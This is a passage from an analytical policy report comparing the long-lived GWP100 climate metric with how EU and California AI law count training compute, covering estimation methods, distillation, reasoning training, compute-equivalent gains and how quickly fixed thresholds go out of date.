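The researchers chose the stocktake because it lets governments reassess every five years which path they are on, and so which metric would be cheapest. The five-year interval is also practical. The National Institute for Environmental Studies notes that conversion factors cannot change continuously, because people need to be able to anticipate policies and carry them out. The researchers wanted the assessments to begin with the first stocktake, although the long-term path was still unknown, so that later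 assessments could build on the first.

The second stocktake would be a better occasion to review the metric than the first. Ministers launched it on 18 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, where they argued largely about overshoot. Roychowdhury (2026), in *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*, reports that developed countries want to phase out fossil fuels quickly to keep the overshoot short and shallow, while developing countries want grants, technology and a fairer division of the work. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the conference never adopted, expressed "deep concern" that peak warming is projected to exceed 1.5°C. A fixed metric is most costly when overshoot is large, so in discussing overshoot, governments already have to cover the facts a review of the metric would need.

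The stocktake's schedule also fits that of the metric reviews. The UNFCCC is accepting submissions until 28 February 2027 on anything people consider relevant, so a research group could send in an assessment of the metric now. The technical assessment begins in June 2027, at the same round of meetings where SBSTA returns to metrics. The stocktake ends in November 2028, and governments must also review the rulebook and the GWP values by that year. But no rule connects these processes, so somebody would have to raise the subject.

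The IPCC's next assessment may not be ready in time for the stocktake. It consists of three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and on cutting emissions, and governments cannot agree when to publish them. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, explains that some want all three in 2028 to meet the stocktake's schedule, while others argue that developing countries need longer to review them. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables under discussion in October. All four put the physical science report, which would contain any new GWP values, in April or May 2028, just before the stocktake's technical stage ends in June. The report on cutting emissions, where one would look for evidence on costs, would come between September 2028 and July 2029, depending on the timetable, which is too late for the technical stage.

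Even those dates are provisional. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had agreed a budget for 2027 but deferred the timetable again, to a March meeting in Singapore. Anyone who wants the cost of GWP100 considered in the stocktake will probably have to rely on existing studies.

### Why GWP100 has lasted

Researchers have argued about GWPs since the IPCC introduced them in 1990, and negotiators know the objections. In 2011, according to the UNFCCC, SBSTA acknowledged that GWP100 has limitations for short-lived gases and that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind". It added that other metrics might be preferable for particular goals. But countries would have to agree on a goal before choosing a metric to suit it, and they disagree about how much weight to give warming in the next few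 decades.

Critics of GWP100 also disagree about what should replace it. GWP20 would raise the factor for methane, GTP100 would lower it, and GWP* would favour countries whose methane emissions are already falling. Each option would clearly leave some parties worse off, so GWP100 can survive as the critics' second choice. The freedom to publish supplementary figures also helps keep GWP100 in place, since a government that prefers GTP can make its case without blocking everyone else's rules.

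The consensus rule is another obstacle to revising the metric. Members of the convention have never agreed on a procedure for voting on matters of substance, so one determined group can block a decision and leave the old metric in force, whatever its merits. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes how the main political text, the "Antalya pact", failed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that countries could not even agree on the agenda item about how the UNFCCC makes decisions. Unfinished items normally pass automatically to the next session, as metrics did shortly before the 2021 study came out, when SBSTA talks ended without conclusions.

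The metric has stayed the same partly through inertia, but also because a stable metric is useful. The UNFCCC lists "consistency and comparability" among the guiding principles of the Paris reporting rules, and changing the metric weakens both. After a change, a country has to recalculate its past emissions, including those of the base year for its target, or its own figures will no longer be comparable over time. Governments have also only just achieved a common metric. The draft COP31 text counted 140 first reports under the new rulebook, all subject to the same GWP100 rule.

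Making a metric hard to change also makes it harder to manipulate. If governments could easily change the conversion factors, those missing their targets would have a strong reason to lobby for more favourable ones, and it would be difficult to tell a scientific correction from an excuse. Kyoto's rule that new values apply only to later targets partly solves this problem, but governments could still bargain over the metric when they set the next target.

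Keeping GWP100 does little harm for now, because under 2°C stabilisation the modelled switch away from it comes only shortly before 2050. The stocktakes due in 2028, 2033, 2038 and 2043 all come before then, so governments could assess the metric several times without changing it. But requiring all countries to use a new value of the existing metric took 11 years. Even if governments could change the time horizon as quickly, which seems optimistic given how much more is at stake, they would need to start in the late 2030s.

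## How is training compute counted across different architectures?

Developers estimate the number of operations used in training either from the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. AI laws weight every operation equally, so the disputes are about which operations to count.

### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass). The training software then calculates how to change the parameters to improve the prediction (the backward pass).

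In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 operations, because the software has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the signals passed between the model's layers. Together that makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

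Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula for most cases in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25.

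The formula omits some of the arithmetic a model uses to relate each token to the others in a text, and this part grows with the length of the text. The omission makes little difference for Llama. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations, and the two differ by about 6 per cent. Meta trained mostly on texts of around 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5 per cent of the training. Developers who trained mainly on very long texts would need a fuller formula.

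Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which means that it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

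DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly rank the model above Llama.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for training compute that uses the "total number of model parameters", but only for some dense language models. For other designs, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations actually performed in each pass, so the count for a mixture-of-experts model excludes idle experts.

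### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the architecture:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take 53,000 A100 chips at full speed, but about 130,000 at 40 per cent utilisation.

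Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough check of one method against the other. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would perform 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and take 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months.

The two methods generally agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds, but a model near a threshold could still be above it by one method and below it by the other.

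The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. Suppose the parameter method gives 8 × 10^24 operations for a model and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25. If the true figure were 9 × 10^24, both estimates would be accurate enough, but only the second would cross the threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues had suggested requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, here 9.5 × 10^24, which would give developers less freedom to choose the more convenient number.

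Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the hardware method for regulation. An outsider can check the number of chips and the hours of use, perhaps with help from a cloud company, while parameter counts and dataset sizes are often trade secrets. But the hardware method cannot easily separate two tasks running on the same chips, and it misses work done on someone else's machines. Only the parameter method lets a developer assign operations to particular stages of training, as it must if the law counts only some stages.

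### Eight bits or sixteen

Computers can store numbers in more or less detail. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because each number has half as many bits. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore do up to twice as much training in the same time on the same chips.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. An A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations and trains for the same time doubles its training compute. US export controls on AI chips instead multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so the A100 scores 4,992 either way. The difference makes sense because the export rules are meant to measure the hardware, which is the same in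 both cases. AI laws use compute to judge the model, and Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Erben and colleagues' advice to count all operations equally is harder to apply to BitNet models, in which most parameters take up only a single bit and simple additions replace most of the multiplications. They suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24. But they derive 0.16 from the energy that each kind of operation uses, not from the number of operations. That amounts to a conversion factor, which conflicts with their own advice.

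The laws also differ in which operations they count. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point ones. A developer who found a way to train largely with integer operations could argue that much of the work does not count in the EU.

### Which operations belong in the total

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to include and leave out.

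| Activity | Counts towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
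| Research experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Pre-training and post-training compute count equally towards the total. Post-training used to add little. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. But post-training took about 20 per cent of the total compute for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3. Including it raises the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, which is still below the EU threshold.

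Reinforcement learning also makes the simple formula less reliable, because the model produces its own training data by trying things out. Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, is an early and extreme case. It learned by playing against itself, using about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the games depended on the program's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

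They would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They think a company that generates such data itself should not face a higher count than one that buys it. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is public. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to produce all 100.

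Whether synthetic data is publicly accessible can greatly change how much compute a developer must count. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length and is then trained on ten of them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so the 100 samples take 200 units of compute. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so the ten samples take 60 units. The developer must count 260 units if it keeps the data private but only 60 if the data is publicly accessible, although the model is identical. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data.

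Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, and makes them the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, giving 10^25, because the combination mostly reuses abilities the ten models already have. Under the Commission's approach, the developer adds up the compute used to train all the parameters it has used, which gives 10^26.

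Distillation, by contrast, can leave much of the compute behind a model uncounted. A developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate a parent model, and the Commission leaves out the parent's own training even though the new model benefits from it. If the parent took 10^26 operations and the new model took 5 × 10^24, the new model stays under the threshold, unless generating private training data with the parent pushes it over. Equal counts under these rules can therefore reflect very different amounts of computation. How far they mean equal capability is a separate question.

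### A lower threshold with a narrower count

The AI Act also places lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose models that do not pose systemic risk. The Act sets no numerical threshold for general-purpose models, so the European Commission supplied one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

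When applying the 10^23 threshold to these models, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. This excludes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which does count towards the 10^25 threshold, so a single model can have two different figures for its training compute.

The Commission based the lower threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each. It used training compute instead of size alone because compute also depends on the amount of training data. One of the models has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens.

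According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission first proposed a figure of 10^22 and then raised it tenfold. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included research models from universities and non-profits, which it later decided did not represent the models the Act should cover.

Training compute is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify in exceptional cases if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

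The guidelines do not bind developers, and the Commission can amend them, but it does not seem to have changed these numbers. The law firm Mayer Brown's July update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still gives the figure as 10^23, although it dates the guidelines to 2026.

### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies further train models that other developers have published. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

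The limit is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as many operations if the model uses ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would apply to minor changes to large models while exempting major changes to small ones.

However, a relative limit can permit large modifications. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model and stay below the limit, even though that exceeds the EU threshold for a new model.

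Thomson-1.0-Large, a model that Thomson Reuters built mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work, is a useful test of how to count compute across architectures. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company started from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time. The final training run took three weeks, and the team had at most 368 NVIDIA B200 chips at any time.

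A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If all 368 chips ran for the full three weeks at 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives

368 × 1,814,400 seconds × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

If utilisation were 20 to 60 per cent, the figure would be between 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23. The run cost less than $450,000, about 1 per cent of the roughly $40 million that Chen and colleagues estimate for the whole development. Much of the rest went on research and experiments, and the Commission does not count compute used only to learn what works.

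To apply the one-third rule, Thomson Reuters also needs to know how much compute the original model took. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as the developers of two of the Commission's eight small examples did. The original would have taken 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations, making the limit a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson Reuters's final run would be about half the limit, so it would not become the provider of a new model. If Thomson Reuters had used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the chips' peak speed would double, and at 60 per cent utilisation the run would reach 1.8 × 10^24 operations and exceed the limit.

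Thomson Reuters would instead become a provider if it could not find out or estimate how much compute Alibaba used. The Commission then replaces the original model's compute with one of its own thresholds. If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Thomson Reuters's final run used about 18 times that much.

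## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Training compute predicts a language model's average performance fairly well, as long as developers build and use their models in similar ways, but it predicts any single skill poorly. It has also become a worse predictor overall since late 2024, when developers began to get large gains from methods that add little or nothing to measured training compute.

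### Scaling laws

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. As training compute rises, loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Its usual form is

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants k and α by training a series of models of different sizes.

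Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for small transformers, the design behind most current language models. They put E at 1.9 and α at 0.093. With these values, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 19 per cent, and halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had found an α of 0.154, at which halving takes 90 times as much compute, but they used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. A scaling law is therefore specific to the data and methods used in training.

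The general pattern also holds across developers. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs were clearly associated with lower loss. But regulators care about harm, which is only indirectly related to loss. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight.

A model's capabilities are hard to predict from its loss. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With a scaling exponent (α) of 0.093, that increase would cut the reducible loss by only a third, yet users noticed a clear leap each time.

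Some sudden leaps in test scores come from the way people mark the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and only the final answer counts. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves about 35 per cent of such problems, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time solves about 90 per cent. Steady improvement on the individual steps therefore looks like a jump in the overall score.

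Averaging over many tasks smooths out much of this. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts combined benchmark scores but is unreliable for individual tasks. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute while other abilities have scaled erratically. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. The difficulty of predicting individual abilities is awkward for lawmakers because the dangers they worry about, such as help with making a pathogen, depend on a few particular skills rather than on average performance.

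### Reasoning training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis of compute-based policies by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. They argue that training compute has since become a less reliable measure. Their main example is reasoning training, in which a developer uses methods such as reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

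OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model of this kind. Its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 50 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of school competition problems. On the same tests, o1 at its high setting scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. The second estimate is consistent with the scaling law above, in which 10 per cent more compute lowers the reducible loss by less than 1 per cent.

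OpenAI has not published these compute figures, so the comparison relies on informed guesses. DeepSeek has disclosed more about its R1-Zero model, whose score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, so the total stayed well below the EU threshold.

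Reasoning training has since grown much larger. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, write that major gains now come from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the software company Cursor said it used more compute to post-train its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train the base model.

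This growth makes the legal count more complete, because EU and California law both include such training, but it does not make all operations equally productive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 therefore ranks below GPT-4.5 on the legal scale, even though it is OpenAI's newer flagship.

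Progress at the frontier also sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The best models gained about 8 points a year on this index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The timing fits the results for individual models, though it does not prove that reasoning training caused the speedup.

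### Distillation

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, can also produce a capable model with little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

The training compute legally attributed to a student model excludes the compute used to train its teacher, so distillation could keep a capable model under the EU threshold. DistilBERT's savings are not a reliable guide to what distillation saves at the frontier, but the technique is common there. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

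A student model usually gets its skills from its teacher model, so a regulator who has examined the teacher has some warning of what the student can do. The warning is weaker if the two models belong to different companies. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training.

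### Compute used after training

Training compute excludes inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it answers or acts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) checked the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order on AI and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of how much the compute used to run a model can matter. AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's programming system, writes many candidate programs and then picks the ones to submit. A version with 300 million parameters that made a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that made a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

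Making a thousand times as many attempts at every answer would be expensive for a company with millions of users, but someone who needs one good answer can do it with little compute. For example, if a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at 2 operations per parameter, then 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 2 × 10^18 operations, or one five-millionth of the EU threshold.

Extra inference has limits. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that when a model can already solve a task some of the time, extra inference often improves results more efficiently than extra reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it could not have done with any amount of inference. Training therefore still matters a great deal, and inference mostly amplifies the skills that training has produced.

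Tools add capability without any training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to other software and databases. Hooker argues that search systems and long prompts can similarly give a model specialist biological data that was not in its training set.

A regulator could not simply add inference compute to the training total. A model has one training total, but its inference compute varies with each question and user, and nobody knows the amount before release.

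### Biological and other specialised models

Compute needs also depend on what a model is built to do. Hooker, using Epoch AI's data, shows that notable models for biology, vision and image generation have typically used far less compute than the largest language models. Multilingual models tend to need more compute with each added language, so a model can exceed a single threshold because it serves many languages, while a narrow model with a dangerous skill falls below it.

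US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, dealt with this by setting a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This had the same effect as counting each operation used to train a biological model as 1,000 operations towards the general threshold. The order was the closest that AI law has come to a conversion factor. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

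The lower threshold soon looked badly placed. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and several others came within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no sign that these models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

The boundary was also easy to avoid. A model trained with 10^24 operations, 49 per cent of them on biological data, would have used nearly five times the biological limit on biology alone. The general threshold would still have applied to it, because biology made up less than half of its training. Some language models, such as Galactica-120B, have biological abilities even though they were not trained mainly on biological data.

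EU law leaves a different gap because its 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. A model that handles only protein sequences would probably not count as one, just like a model that only plays chess, however much compute its training used.

### Compute-equivalent gain

AI law gives every operation the same weight, but reasoning training and distillation show that some operations achieve far more than others. The nearest thing AI has to a GWP factor is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a given improvement. Davidson and colleagues introduced it as a "common currency" for comparing very different techniques. The calculation has three steps:

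1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

If a new technique lets a model match one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. These estimates come from published results rather than new experiments. Many are only minimums, based on a small model with the technique beating a larger one without it.

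| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
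| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technical tests, over 67 on maths | 10% | Same |
| Training a model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Same |

The values vary so much between tasks partly because compute helps more with some tasks than with others. In one of the studies Davidson and colleagues used, a better way of checking answers raised a maths score by 8 points, while 200 times as much compute raised it by 20. The gain is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/5), or about 4,800. A very large value can therefore reflect a weak effect of compute as well as a strong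 effect of the technique. If the ordinary model cannot do the task at all, the gain has no meaningful value.

The compute saved by a better design also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they largely replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The ratio changes because loss falls with compute at a different exponent for each design. If the exponent is a for the older design and b for the newer one, the ratio is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the older design's compute, and it stays constant only if a and b are equal.

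The researchers estimate a 352-fold gain for an early kind of transformer at about 10^22 operations, a typical size for a 2023 training run. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had fewer than 30 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Other improvements had much the same effect at every size tested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs.

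Compute-equivalent gains are also hard to combine. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested have separate gains that multiply to 21.7, but together they achieved only 7.9. Emissions can simply be added, so 280 tonnes of CO2-equivalent from one gas field and 280 from another always make 560. Every GWP also uses CO2 as its reference, but AI researchers have no agreed reference model. Mixture-of-experts transformers have a steady gain of about 2 over ordinary transformers, but their gain over LSTMs keeps growing as training runs get larger.

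Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the method to reasoning models. The study fits a curve linking pre-training compute to test scores, then finds the point on it that matches the reasoning model's score. The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across several models and tests, gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Data from Anthropic's Claude models suggest that reasoning training and longer thinking during use contribute about equally. But about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and gains were especially small in writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

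These figures imply a rough conversion factor between reasoning training and pre-training. If reasoning training adds 10 per cent to a model's compute and makes it perform like a model with ten times as much, each reasoning operation improves performance as much as about 90 pre-training operations. Half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from longer thinking. Training alone accounts for a gain of about 3.2 times (the square root of 10), which lowers the factor to about 22, though for fiction it is close to zero.

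Methane's factor also ranges widely, from 4 to 84, depending on the metric and time horizon. Once governments have chosen both, however, the remaining uncertainty is about 40 per cent for GWP100. A legislator who had chosen a task and a reference model would still face much greater uncertainty about the factor for reasoning training, which might change with the next model.

Some people use rough factors anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would ban training above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. This in effect treats each post-training operation as ten times as significant as a training operation. Forecasters go further by using "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by an estimate of how much more efficient methods have become. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on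 effective compute but acknowledges that it reduces progress to a single dimension. For example, it does not distinguish between achieving an existing ability with less compute and achieving a new one.

According to Epoch AI's policy analysis, governments could simply update the threshold from time to time if better pre-training were the only change. But changing the threshold cannot correct how the metric weights pre-training, reasoning training and distillation relative to one another.

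### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. A new architecture could disrupt the relationship between compute and performance. Two models can also have the same training compute when only one has had safety training. No government has justified setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than at another figure.

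Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by number of parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The leaderboard shows that small models improved rapidly, but not that they had overtaken the best large models of the time.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds, which are meant only as a first filter before evaluations. Hooker's point about safety training then matters much less, since a regulator would discover the difference when evaluating the models. Epoch AI makes a similar case in its policy analysis and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute.

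This kind of filter can work even if training compute ranks the models above the threshold poorly. GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5 on training compute, but that matters little if both are above 10^25. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that GPT-4 and similar models already qualified under the EU rule. Gundlach and colleagues' findings also favour the filter, because if new methods help most in large training runs, the developers that use the most compute should stay ahead. But the same study attributes most of the efficiency gains it measured to a single change of architecture, which supports Hooker's warning that the next such change could make an existing threshold irrelevant.

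Errors below the threshold are more serious because the models it misses may get no scrutiny. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold works only if models trained below it are not dangerous. DeepSeek's reasoning models show how capable a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now be. Caputo adds that if huge-scale pre-training matters less, more companies will be able to build frontier models, and regulators will no longer be able to rely on watching a few familiar companies. A count that leaves out productive uses of compute also gives developers a reason to shift work to those uses.

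The evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's view that compute is a bad measure of how dangerous a model is. But it does not show that compute is useless for finding the leading developers' largest models. Ansari's 2026 review finds broad agreement that thresholds are useful for screening but inadequate on their own. The EU has a partial remedy for models its threshold misses, because the Commission can, based on its own assessment, classify a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. It first has to learn about the model by some means other than the threshold, though.

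## How quickly does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date within a few years for two reasons. Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so models below the threshold come to match those that legislators wanted to cover. The largest training runs also keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the leaders. Researchers know fairly well how fast training runs grow, but they disagree widely about how fast methods improve.

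### Less compute for the same capability

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset contains test results for more than 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, 231 of which came with enough information to use. The tests measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Researchers have used these tests for many years, so the scores of old and new models can be compared.

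The study starts from a scaling law that treats the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

It then assumes that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A 2023 model performs as if it were larger than it is and had seen more text, by factors that grow at a steady rate each year. Fitting the equation to the data, with no more than three models from any one paper, gives both rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and their doubling times combine as follows:

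1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)

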